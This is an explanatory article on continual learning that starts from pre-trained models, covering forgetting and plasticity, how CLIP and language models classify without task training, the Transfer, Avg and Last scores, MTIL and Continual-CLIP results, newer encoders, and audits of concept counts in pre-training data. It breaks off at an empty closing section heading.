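# Continual learning from pre-trained models: what zero-shot ability offers and how later training changes it

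## What continual learning is, and why it now starts from pre-trained models

Continual learning, also called lifelong or incremental learning, is the study of how to train one model on tasks that arrive one after another, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. Ordinary training assumes that all the examples are available at once and come in random order. That assumption often fails in practice. Biologists describe a new species or a company adds a product line, and by then the old training data may be too large or too private to keep.

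For most of its history, the field studied networks that began with random weights. Since the early 2020s, researchers have usually started from a pre-trained model, also called a foundation model, which has already been trained on a large, broad dataset. Such a model can often do part of a new task before any training on it. This gives later training a head start, but later training can also damage that ability. While a network that starts from random weights can forget only the tasks in its own sequence, a pre-trained model can also get worse at tasks it hasn't reached yet or tasks outside the sequence.

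### Learning in sequence, forgetting and plasticity

In continual learning, a model is trained on a sequence of datasets, D1 to DT. At stage t, training uses only Dt, perhaps with a small store of older examples, but the model should do well on every task up to t. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, express this aim as minimizing the sum of expected losses over all tasks so far. The data behind most of that sum are no longer available, so each training step lowers the loss on the current task without accounting for its effect on earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier tasks therefore tends to fall, which is called forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" when the drop is steep.

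An experiment in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) shows roughly how large the problem is. A small network was trained on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. When the examples from all the tasks were shuffled together, the network reached an average accuracy of 89% after five passes over the data. When it learned the tasks in order, with five passes over each, its average accuracy was only 43%. This was lower than the 53% it reached with a single pass over each task.

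Plasticity is a model's capacity to learn new tasks well, and there is a trade-off between it and retaining old tasks. Freezing every weight prevents both forgetting and learning, while large updates help with the new task but overwrite what the model learned from old ones. The standard methods try to reduce this trade-off. Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Distillation trains the model to reproduce the outputs of another model, often an earlier copy of itself. Other methods give each task its own part of the network.

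The difficulty of the problem depends on what the model receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the usual classification and illustrates it with the ten handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each.

| Setting | Input at test time | Required answer in the digit example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image and the task it belongs to | Which of that task's two digits it is |
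| Domain-incremental | The image only | Whether the digit is even or odd |
| Class-incremental | The image only | Which of the ten digits it is |

In task-incremental learning, one could avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task, so van de Ven and colleagues argue that the real challenge is to share what the tasks have in common. Domain-incremental learning keeps the same set of answers while the inputs change, as when a driving system has to handle new weather. Class-incremental learning is usually the hardest. A model that learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must also tell cats from cows, although no training stage included both.

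### Why the field changed its starting point

The shift to pre-trained models is recent. In December 2021, *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2021) called the role of pre-trained starting weights under-explored. That same month, *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method built entirely around a pre-trained vision model that was left unchanged. In May 2022, *Continual Learning with Foundation Models* (Ostapenko, Lesort and colleagues, 2022) described pre-training on an outside dataset as rare in continual learning, though it listed a handful of earlier studies that did it. Two years later there was enough work for a survey, *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The idea is much older. Mehta and colleagues point out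 that enabling lifelong learning was one of the original motives for transfer learning, and that a workshop discussed it in 1995.

The plainest reason to start from a pre-trained model is that training a new one is expensive. CLIP, an image-text model common in this literature, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest CLIP model of one type took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. For language models at the scale of GPT-4.5, *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates in the tens of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford to repeat such training whenever the world changes. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) therefore treats further pre-training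 on new text as the more practical way to update a language model when compute is limited.

Most outsiders could not repeat the pre-training run even with the money, because they do not have the data. *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about CLIP, whose training set is private. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data for released models is usually unpublished. Without the data, outsiders can change a model only by updating its existing weights, and they cannot replay the original examples as a safeguard against forgetting.

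Pre-trained models also have two advantages of their own. First, a classifier can build on their features, the vector of numbers a model computes for an input. If these features already separate the classes of a new task, little in the model has to change, and the parts that stay fixed cannot cause forgetting. Second, some pre-trained models give usable answers before any training on the task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato raised this possibility in 2017 but left it to future research. They identified tasks by integers, from which a model can infer nothing about the task, but noted that a richer description, such as a paragraph of ordinary language, might let a model handle a task it had not yet learned. Class names for CLIP and instructions for language models are descriptions of this kind.

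### Starting weights, frozen features, fixed reference

"Starting from a pre-trained model" covers at least three different procedures, which put different things at risk.

One way to use a pre-trained model is to start from its weights and update all of them on one task after another, as one would with random starting weights. Without any protection against forgetting, this is called sequential fine-tuning. Mehta and colleagues studied this approach because fine-tuning is typically the most accurate way to transfer a model to a new task, but they note that it leaves the model open to severe forgetting.

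A frozen model, by contrast, keeps its weights and serves only as a feature extractor. The simplest classifier on top averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Learning another class adds an average and leaves the existing ones unchanged, though accuracy on old classes can still drop because there are more classes to confuse them with. In the experiments of Ostapenko and colleagues, the frozen model processed each image once, and a small classifier was then trained on the stored features. Fine-tuning the whole network with replay took almost 100 times as much compute, and on average it improved accuracy substantially only on data unlike the pre-training data.

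Methods that add small trainable parts, such as adapters, to a frozen model fall between these two. Wang and colleagues instead train a pool of "prompts", short sequences of vectors that the system places in front of the image's vectors. For each image, the system retrieves the prompts whose keys best match the image's features, so it needs no information about which task the image comes from. The additions amount to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Zhou and colleagues observe that the system can still forget, because the prompts and keys keep changing as training goes on and later tasks can overwrite them.

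Finally, the original model can be a fixed reference that later training stays close to. Zheng and colleagues do this with CLIP by using the original model as a teacher for distillation. While training on a new task, they also feed a set of unrelated images and texts to both the original and the current model, and penalise the current one when its pattern of image-text similarities departs from the original's. The images need no labels, need not match the texts, and need not come from CLIP's own training data, which is private. They also average the weights at regular intervals, beginning with the original ones, so that the result stays closer to the original model than the latest weights do.

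Ostapenko and colleagues defined external pre-training as training on a separate dataset "for which forgetting is not considered". Zheng and colleagues later measured this forgetting by how far the continually trained model falls below the original on tasks it has yet to learn, so a drop on those tasks counts as a loss.

### How CLIP classifies an image without training on the task

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Each step of pre-training used 32,768 matching image-text pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors of matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 when their directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

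Classification reuses this ability. Radford and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Put each class name into a sentence, by default "A photo of a {label}." The texts in the pre-training data were seldom single words, so a sentence resembles them more than a bare name does.
2. Compute a vector for each sentence with the text encoder. These vectors can serve for every image in the task.
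3. Compute a vector for the image with the image encoder.
4. Take the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each sentence's vector.
5. Multiply the similarities by a constant that CLIP learned during pre-training, with an upper limit of 100, and turn the results into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each value and divides by the total.

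The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Suppose that an image has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with the sentences for cat, dog and car, and that the constant is 100. Multiplying the similarities by the constant gives 28, 25 and 20. Their exponentials, relative to the largest, are 1, e⁻³ (about 0.05) and e⁻⁸ (about 0.0003). Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0%. Without the constant, the probabilities would be 34.6%, 33.5% and 31.9%.

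The constant affects only the confidence of the answer, not which class ranks first. If the similarity for "dog" rose by a little more than 0.03, the prediction would change to "dog". Even a small shift in the vectors during later training can therefore change what CLIP predicts on a task that the training was not meant to affect.

The classes are given as text, so a new task needs no new output layer. The list of class names covers only the relevant task in the task-incremental setting and all tasks in the sequence in the class-incremental setting.

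### How a language model follows an instruction

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. To make it do a task, one writes the task into the text. For example, one can write an instruction to translate a sentence into French, followed by the sentence, and take the model's continuation as the answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 this way, without changing its weights. For a question with fixed options, one can take the candidate answer with the highest probability. But Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, point out that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and so leave too little for the word itself. They therefore list the permitted answers in the input.

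A model fresh from pre-training is often poor at following instructions, because little of its training text has that form. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and its accuracy on other types of task improved. To test one type of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they left every dataset of that type out of the fine-tuning. Only their large models improved; in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training made performance on new tasks worse. Many language models used in continual-learning studies have already had instruction training, so calling them "untrained" means only that they have not yet been trained on the study's sequence of tasks.

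### Zero-shot accuracy, few-shot accuracy and the quality of features

Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on a task that the model has not been trained on in the sequence, given only a description such as class names or an instruction. It is easy to confuse with few-shot accuracy and linear-probe accuracy. With CLIP, all three can be measured using a linear classifier on the image features, and they differ in where the weights come from. For zero-shot accuracy, the text encoder computes the weights from the class names. For few-shot accuracy, the weights are instead fitted to a few labelled images per class. A linear probe fits them to the whole training set, and its accuracy is the usual measure of feature quality.

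Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did as well, on average, as a classifier fitted to four images per class on the same features. On most datasets, CLIP's zero-shot performance was 10 to 25 percentage points below that of a classifier fitted to all the training images, so the features could support better classification than CLIP achieved from the class names alone.

For language models, Brown and colleagues instead use "few-shot" to mean placing worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the input text without changing the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

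These differences determine what we can conclude from a continual-learning result. Many of the vision studies use a model pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images. Such a model has good features but no text encoder, so it has no zero-shot accuracy in CLIP's sense, and its success on a new task is evidence only about its features. Further training of CLIP could shift its image vectors relative to its text vectors, which would lower zero-shot accuracy even if a new classifier fitted to the shifted features still worked well.

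### Scores for what a model keeps, learns and loses

Nearly all the scores in this field come from a table with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. The example below shows invented accuracies, in per cent, for three tasks learned in the order A, B, C.

| Stage | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (original model) | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| After training on A | 80 | 50 | 66 |
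| After training on B | 70 | 85 | 58 |
| After training on C | 65 | 78 | 90 |

Accuracy on each task just after training on it, here 80, 85 and 90, measures plasticity. Forgetting is the later fall from those values. Task A falls 15 points, from 80 to 65, and task B falls 7, from 85 to 78, for a mean of 11. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato record the same quantity with the opposite sign, here −11, and call it backward transfer.

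Zheng and colleagues introduced three more scores along with MTIL (Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning), a benchmark of 11 image datasets with 1,201 classes in total. The datasets include images of aircraft, flowers and food, as well as satellite photographs.

- **Transfer** is the accuracy on tasks the model has yet to learn. It averages within each task first, so that every task counts equally. Task B has one such value, 50. Task C has two, 66 and 58, with a mean of 62. Transfer is the mean of 50 and 62, which is 56.
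- **Avg** is the mean over all tasks and all stages after training begins, here the nine numbers below the first row: 71.3.
- **Last** is the mean accuracy on all tasks at the end, here the bottom row: 77.7.

A Transfer score means little without the original model's score on the same tasks. Task A is excluded because Transfer never includes the task the model learns first. The original model scores 60 on B and 70 on C, a mean of 65, so the loss of zero-shot ability is 9 points. On the MTIL benchmark, the original CLIP's Transfer score is 69.4 in one task order and 65.4 in the other, only because a different dataset comes first and is left out.

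Last can rise while Transfer falls. In the example, the average over the three tasks rises from 56.7 for the untrained model to 77.7 for the final model, which hides the drop in scores on B and C before the model was trained on them. By the end of the final stage, the model has been trained on every task in the table, so none of these scores measures what it can still do on tasks outside the sequence.

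An older score with a similar name can mislead here. The "forward transfer" of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato takes the accuracy on each task just before training on it and subtracts the accuracy of a randomly initialised model:

Forward transfer = mean over tasks i = 2, …, T of [R(i−1, i) − b(i)]

R(i−1, i) is the accuracy on task i after training on the task before it, and b(i) is the accuracy of the random model. If tasks B and C have ten classes each, a random model scores about 10%, so forward transfer is the mean of 50 − 10 and 58 − 10, or +44. The score is positive even though the training sequence lowered accuracy on B from 60 to 50 and on C from 70 to 58, because it includes the accuracy the model had already gained from pre-training. The random baseline was sensible for networks that started from random weights, but the relevant baseline for a pre-trained model is its accuracy before the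 sequence, shown in the untrained row of the table.

Other papers use the term "forward transfer" for a different quantity. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines it as the accuracy on a task just after learning it, minus the accuracy of a separate model trained on that task alone. This measures whether earlier tasks helped the model learn the new one, and doesn't involve zero-shot prediction.

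All of these numbers also depend on how the experimenter divides the training into tasks. Korte and colleagues stress that forgetting and transfer can change with this division even when the training itself does not. Suppose the training above used the same examples in the same order, but the experimenter treated B and C as a single task. The fall on B would no longer be counted, leaving only A's fall of 15 points, so mean forgetting would rise from 11 to 15 even though the model's weights would be identical.

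## Scores before training: what a pre-trained model can do on a new task

Zheng and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy on the 11 MTIL datasets, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each dataset. They used ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model that later studies of this benchmark also use. Each copy learned only one task and had no earlier tasks to forget, so its accuracy is a rough ceiling for a continual learner that starts from the same weights.

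| Dataset | Images | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Land use from satellites | 54.9 | 98.9 | 44.0 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 59.4 | 99.6 | 40.2 |
| Aircraft | Aircraft models | 24.3 | 62.0 | 37.7 |
| DTD | Textures | 44.6 | 79.5 | 34.9 |
| Flowers | Flower species | 71.0 | 97.5 | 26.5 |
| Cars | Car models | 64.7 | 89.6 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny photographs of everyday things | 68.2 | 89.6 | 21.4 |
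| SUN397 | Scenes | 65.2 | 81.8 | 16.6 |
| Caltech101 | Common objects | 88.4 | 95.1 | 6.7 |
| Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 89.0 | 94.7 | 5.7 |
| Food | Dishes | 88.5 | 92.7 | 4.2 |
| Mean | | 65.3 | 89.2 | 23.9 |

Without further training, CLIP comes within 7 points of the fine-tuned copies on dishes, pets and common objects. It falls furthest behind them on satellite images (EuroSAT) and digits (MNIST). The number of classes does not explain this, since EuroSAT and MNIST have only ten each and Food has 101. Zheng and colleagues attribute these gaps to a shortage of relevant image-text pairs in the pre-training data, an explanation that audits of such data can test. CLIP does well at the fine-grained task of telling 37 breeds of cat and dog apart, possibly because people often name the breed when they post a picture of a pet. They probably name the exact variant of an airliner less often.

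A low zero-shot score can mean that the model links images poorly to class names or that it struggles to tell the images apart. The first is probably the problem for digits and satellite images, because the same network classifies almost all of them correctly when trained with labels. On Aircraft, even the fine-tuned copy reaches only 62.0%. The visual differences are hard for a model of this size, and better class names would not be enough.

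### Continual-CLIP

Thengane, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner*, showed that CLIP matched or beat the best trained continual learners on several standard benchmarks without further training. They froze both of CLIP's encoders. When a new group of classes arrived, they added the class names to the list of possible labels and tested the model on all the classes so far. They called this method Continual-CLIP.

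On CIFAR-100, with ten new classes at each of ten steps, CLIP without further training finished at 66.7% (Zheng and colleagues later ran it and got 65.9%). The best competitor, DER, which enlarges its network for every task, finished at 65.2%, and DyTox+, a network trained from random weights, finished at 62.3%. DER was slightly ahead on accuracy averaged over the ten steps, 75.4% to 75.2%. Longer sequences favoured CLIP, because dividing the classes into more steps doesn't affect a model that isn't trained on them. With 50 steps of two classes each, CLIP again finished at 66.7%, while DyTox+ dropped to 51.1%. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, CLIP finished at 67.7% and the best trained method at 60.2%.

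CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell as the sequence went on. It averaged 75.2% over the ten steps and was 66.7% at the end. Accuracy fell because the model had more class names to choose from, and so more ways to be wrong, not because it had forgotten anything. For example, it misclassified mice as shrews. Some of the decline in any class-incremental curve has this cause, so a falling curve alone is weak evidence of forgetting.

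The comparison was uneven as a test of algorithms, because the competing methods had learned from CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and CLIP from 8,000 times as many image-text pairs. Thengane and colleagues also warn that CLIP's pre-training data may have included some of the test classes. The result is therefore little help in deciding how best to learn from a sequence, but it does show that a final score in the sixties on CIFAR-100 is no longer proof of continual learning, since a model can reach that score without any continual learning.

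A method that starts from CLIP should therefore get credit only for what it adds to CLIP. Zheng and colleagues' method finished the ten-step sequence at 73.7%, which is 11.3 points above DyTox+ but only 7.7 above CLIP without further training. With 50 steps, its margin over CLIP shrank to 1.4 points.

Trained methods have since pulled clear, though not everywhere. He, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*, list Continual-CLIP beside more than a dozen trained methods that use the same CLIP model. These are the final accuracies of the untrained model and of their own method, SeGP-CL:

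| Benchmark, in ten steps | Untrained CLIP (%) | SeGP-CL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 75.4 | 80.5 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.2 | 80.1 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 65.2 | 92.8 |

Training adds nearly 29 points on birds but only 5 on the ImageNet subset. On that subset, four of the trained methods in He and colleagues' comparison score lower than the model they started from: PROOF at 72.5%, L2P++ at 67.2%, SLCA at 59.9% and CODA-Prompt at 34.8%. PROOF's score might look respectable if it were compared only with those of other trained methods.

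### Uses of the untrained model

The original model can serve as a baseline and also handle tasks that the continual learner has not yet trained on. *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen CLIP in this way. For every task it learns, the system summarizes the image features as a few clusters, each with a mean and a covariance, and stores this summary. It then compares each new image with the stored summaries. If one fits well enough, the system uses the adapters for that task, and otherwise it uses frozen CLIP. Accuracy on tasks it has not yet learned therefore stays almost the same as the original model's, with a Transfer score of 69.3 against 69.4. But on those tasks the system is only as accurate as CLIP, so before training on digits it still misreads about four in ten.

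Zero-shot ability is also useful when there are no labels, or when the labels may be wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images, then rechecked difficult ones where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with the new labels. Annotators saw both answers without knowing where each came from. In about half of these cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or alongside an existing label.

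The zero-shot score also helps people decide whether training is worthwhile. On Food, full fine-tuning gains 4 points, and training on a small dataset can lower accuracy. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of CLIP on five images per class, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.3% on Food and from 89.0% to 84.9% on Pets, but rose from 54.9% to 91.7% on EuroSAT. Someone with a new task can check whether it is more like Food or EuroSAT by first labelling a modest test set. With 400 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is 2 points, which is precise enough to distinguish the two cases.

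### Wording, confidence and labels without useful names

A zero-shot score depends on the wording of the prompts as well as on the model. Thengane and colleagues tried three sets of names for the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the same sentence. Names hand-edited by Radford and colleagues gave 66.6%, the dataset's default names 64.4%, and the first synonym for each class 64.0%. One of the edits changed "nail" to "metal nail" because CLIP had associated the word with fingernails. The sentence matters too, but using more sentences does not necessarily help. On 100 ImageNet classes, averaging the text vectors from 80 templates gave 75.5%, practically the same as the single template "a good photo of a {category}". Averaging the scores from the 80 templates instead gave 72.1%.

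Those differences are small, and they come from photographs of objects with familiar names. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) applied four CLIP models to scanned archive pages, using several sets of descriptions for the page types. Accuracy averaged 35.7%. A small model with detailed descriptions reached 50.1%, while a larger one with short descriptions reached only 41.7%, but neither the model nor the descriptions clearly accounted for the variation. Longer descriptions do not always help. On satellite images, *Beyond Templates* (2026) found that simple templates did better on average than descriptions written by language models, although the order varied between datasets and no language model was consistently best. Choosing good wording may therefore require labelled examples, which would reduce the advantage of classifying without labels.

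One way to avoid choosing a prompt's wording by hand is to replace the words around the class name with vectors that the model learns. In class-incremental learning, this reintroduces forgetting. *Preserving Cross-Modal Consistency for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned prompts become biased towards the most recent classes when earlier data are no longer available. Handwritten prompts remain stable, but they do not adapt to the task.

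CLIP's confidence in its answers can also be unreliable. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right. Nothing in CLIP's procedure guarantees this on a new task. The constant that scales its similarities comes from pre-training and stays the same for any list of class names. CLIP also gives an answer, possibly a confident one, when an image shows something that is not on the list, and a continual learner will keep meeting such images until someone adds the missing names. Even ImageNet contains images that fit none of its classes. Kisel and colleagues found no correct class for 4.3% of the images they relabelled.

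Some labels have no informative name. In one common medical benchmark, the classes are grades of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a small CLIP model has an accuracy of 3.8% on this task. Averaged over the classes, its accuracy is 20.2%, about the 20% expected from guessing among five grades. A model that assigned nearly every eye the same rare grade would produce this pattern. After further training on a general collection of images and captions, accuracy rose to 52.7%, but the average over classes rose only to 28.7%. Most of the increase in accuracy seems to come from a change in the grade the model predicts most often. Tasks like this can distort any average of zero-shot scores, in either direction.

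Methods built on CLIP can do poorly on the same tasks as zero-shot CLIP. In *CLIP with Generative Latent Replay* (2024), zero-shot CLIP did well on cars and on renditions of common objects but failed on medical images, where competing methods that relied on CLIP showed a similar drop.

### What newer models have fixed

CLIP was released in 2021, and several of its weak scores are out of date. Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 classify images in the same way but were trained on about 10 billion image-text pairs, and Meta's Perception Encoder was trained on 5.4 billion. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives zero-shot scores for six of the MTIL datasets, shown here beside Zheng and colleagues' figures for CLIP. The SigLIP 2 model has an image encoder about the same size as CLIP's ViT-B/16, while the largest Perception Encoder is about 20 times as large and uses higher-resolution images.

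| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot (%) | CLIP, fine-tuned (%) | SigLIP 2, zero-shot (%) | Largest Perception Encoder, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.3 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 78.2 |
| Cars | 64.7 | 89.6 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| Flowers | 71.0 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 91.4 |
| SUN397 | 65.2 | 81.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 |
| Pets | 89.0 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| Food | 88.5 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 96.9 |

On Cars, Pets and Food, SigLIP 2 without training on the task scores higher than fine-tuned CLIP. The largest Perception Encoder does so on Aircraft as well. For these tasks, switching to a newer model would help more than any method of training CLIP in sequence, since fine-tuned CLIP's score is roughly the upper limit for such methods.

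Pre-trained models have improved on digits and textures but still score below fine-tuned CLIP. The original SigLIP, at the same size as CLIP's ViT-B/16, scores 83.6% on MNIST in *MIEB* (2025), a large benchmark of image models, and 64.7% on textures in *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026). Fine-tuned CLIP scores about 15 points higher on each.

Scores on EuroSAT before training have barely improved. The same SigLIP model gets 41.1% in *MIEB*, below CLIP's 54.9%, though differences in wording may account for part of that. In *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a larger SigLIP 2 model scores 43.3% before training and 96.4% once the training sequence has reached EuroSAT. The largest Perception Encoder scores 75.8% on RESISC, another dataset of satellite and aerial pictures, so such pictures are not beyond these models in general. Identifying species also remains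 difficult. The same Perception Encoder scores only 41.1% on iNaturalist 2017, which covers thousands of plants and animals. On detecting tumour tissue in microscope slides, most of the SigLIP models in *MIEB* score within 5 points of the 50% expected from guessing.

Multimodal language models, which take in images and answer in words, can also classify images zero-shot, but for some time they did so less accurately than the CLIP-type image encoders they usually contain. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 of these models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on ImageNet, Flowers, Pets and Food, giving five options per question. Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its own image encoder, used in the ordinary CLIP way, averaged 86.7%. The best of the 15, Qwen2-VL, was 4.6 points behind its encoder. Much of the encoders'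 ability to distinguish the classes was lost in the models' answers.

Kisel and colleagues compared larger models on all of ImageNet's classes. GPT-4o scored 76.4%, SigLIP 2 scored 84.1%, and the best classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels scored 90.1%. Faulty labels caused a good part of the difference. On the corrected labels, the scores were 82.4%, 87.1% and 90.0%.

The format of the question mattered even more. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when it chose among four options and the wrong ones were random. Its accuracy fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were easy to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when it chose among all 1,000 class names. Multiple-choice results are therefore a poor guide to performance in class-incremental learning, where the list of classes keeps growing. Some models also give answers that are not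 on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did so for 27% of images, and matching those answers to the nearest class name raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%.

The frontier models of late 2026 can do much harder visual tasks without further training. *AdaLoop* (2026) covers 24 of them, including counting points, completing jigsaws and working out how a shape folds. GPT-6 Astra solves 92.6% of the standard problems and 80.6% of a set from outside the standard distribution. Gemini 4 Argon solves 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solves 71.3% and 48.7%. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each solve around 30% of the standard problems and fewer than 15% of those outside the distribution.

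## Audits of pre-training data: how new are the new tasks?

A model that does well on a task before any training on it may have generalised from related material, or the same classes may have appeared many times in its pre-training data. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two, so researchers have searched the pre-training data. If a model can already recognise the classes in a benchmark, learning them in sequence is much easier than it looks, though this may not matter to someone who only needs a working model.

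Part of the confusion comes from the term "zero-shot", which used to describe recognising classes absent from all of a model's training. Here it means only that the model wasn't trained on the task in question, so CLIP's score on recognising dishes counts as zero-shot even though the web is full of captioned food pictures.

### Counting concepts in image-text data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Most were class names or nouns from captions. They then counted how often each concept occurs in public pre-training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs:

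1. They indexed the words of all captions in their dictionary forms. For a name of several words, they looked for captions containing every one of them.
2. They ran an image-tagging model, RAM++, over the pictures, with a description of each concept written by GPT-4. A concept counted as present if the tagger gave it a probability of at least 0.7.
3. They kept only the pairs in which both searches found the concept.

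The last step matters because captions often don't describe the picture. In YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs, the image and caption shared no concept in 36% of pairs. In LAION-400M, a much larger web collection, the figure was 5%.

For CLIP models trained on these sets, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count. The same pattern appeared with other prompts, with counts from captions or images alone, and in tests of image retrieval and image generation. Udandarao and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Parashar and colleagues, which counted only captions in another web collection and supports their finding. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, of four models with the same architecture, ViT-B/16:

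| Pre-training set | No matching pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

A relation of this kind makes progress expensive. In the LAION-400M row, accuracy rises by 18.6 points between the 1–10 column and the last one. That is three tenfold increases, or about 6.2 points for each. If the relation were exact, it would be

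accuracy = a + 6.2 × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of matching pairs and a is a constant. A concept with 5 pairs would score about 52%, one with 50 pairs 58%, one with 500 pairs 65% and one with 5,000 pairs 71%. The first gain of 6 points takes 45 more pairs, the second 450 and the third 4,500. To reach 83%, the concept would need 500,000 pairs. The real steps are less even (5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points), and nothing guarantees that the line continues beyond the data. In the two smallest sets, accuracy even dips for the most common concepts, perhaps because many of them are ambiguous words such as "watch" and "bear".

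Qin and colleagues needed only five labelled examples per class to bring CLIP's accuracy above 90% on satellite pictures, which takes far fewer resources than training a larger model. For rare concepts, this is a strong reason to train an existing model further instead of waiting for a larger one.

### Does exposure explain the accuracy?

Models might do well on common concepts only because their pre-training data contain near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million image-text pairs from LAION and removed the 50 million whose images most resembled ImageNet's validation images. A model trained on the rest was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in the training data. The check is weaker for the other 16 classification datasets, because they compared images only with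 ImageNet's.

Rare concepts may also be harder. Many of the rarest are bird species or aircraft variants, which people also find hard to tell apart. A second control is relevant here because the relation also held for a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs, whose mix of concepts was deliberately different from the web's. But neither control varied the number of examples of one concept while keeping everything else the same, as a causal test would require. The straight lines also describe averages over many concepts, and a single concept can lie far from them.

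Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the success of such models "does not constitute 'zero-shot' generalization". This seems too strong given their own figures. Models trained on LAION-400M score 52.1% on concepts with fewer than ten matching pairs, which is higher than models trained on CC-12M score on concepts with 100 to 1,000 pairs. The LAION-400M models score 51.8% even on concepts with no matching pairs. The larger dataset seems to help with concepts that it hardly contains, as expected if the models generalise from related pictures and words.

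Undercounting is the other possible explanation. The search for "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan" requires all four words, so a photograph captioned "my old Volvo" is not counted. The strict threshold for image tags also misses some pictures, and a larger dataset will contain more of these. The counts therefore show that accuracy and exposure are correlated, but they cannot show that exposure produced a particular correct answer.

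They also don't distinguish between kinds of picture. Zheng and colleagues attributed CLIP's weak scores on some MTIL datasets to a shortage of relevant pre-training pairs. The audit fits this explanation for aircraft, since variants such as the A310 and MD-11 are among the rarest concepts. It is less informative about satellite images, because a concept can be common in the data while satellite views of it are rare. For example, the description of "pasture land" supplied to the tagger mentions open land covered with grass, so a photograph taken at ground level would match it.

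### Models with private training data

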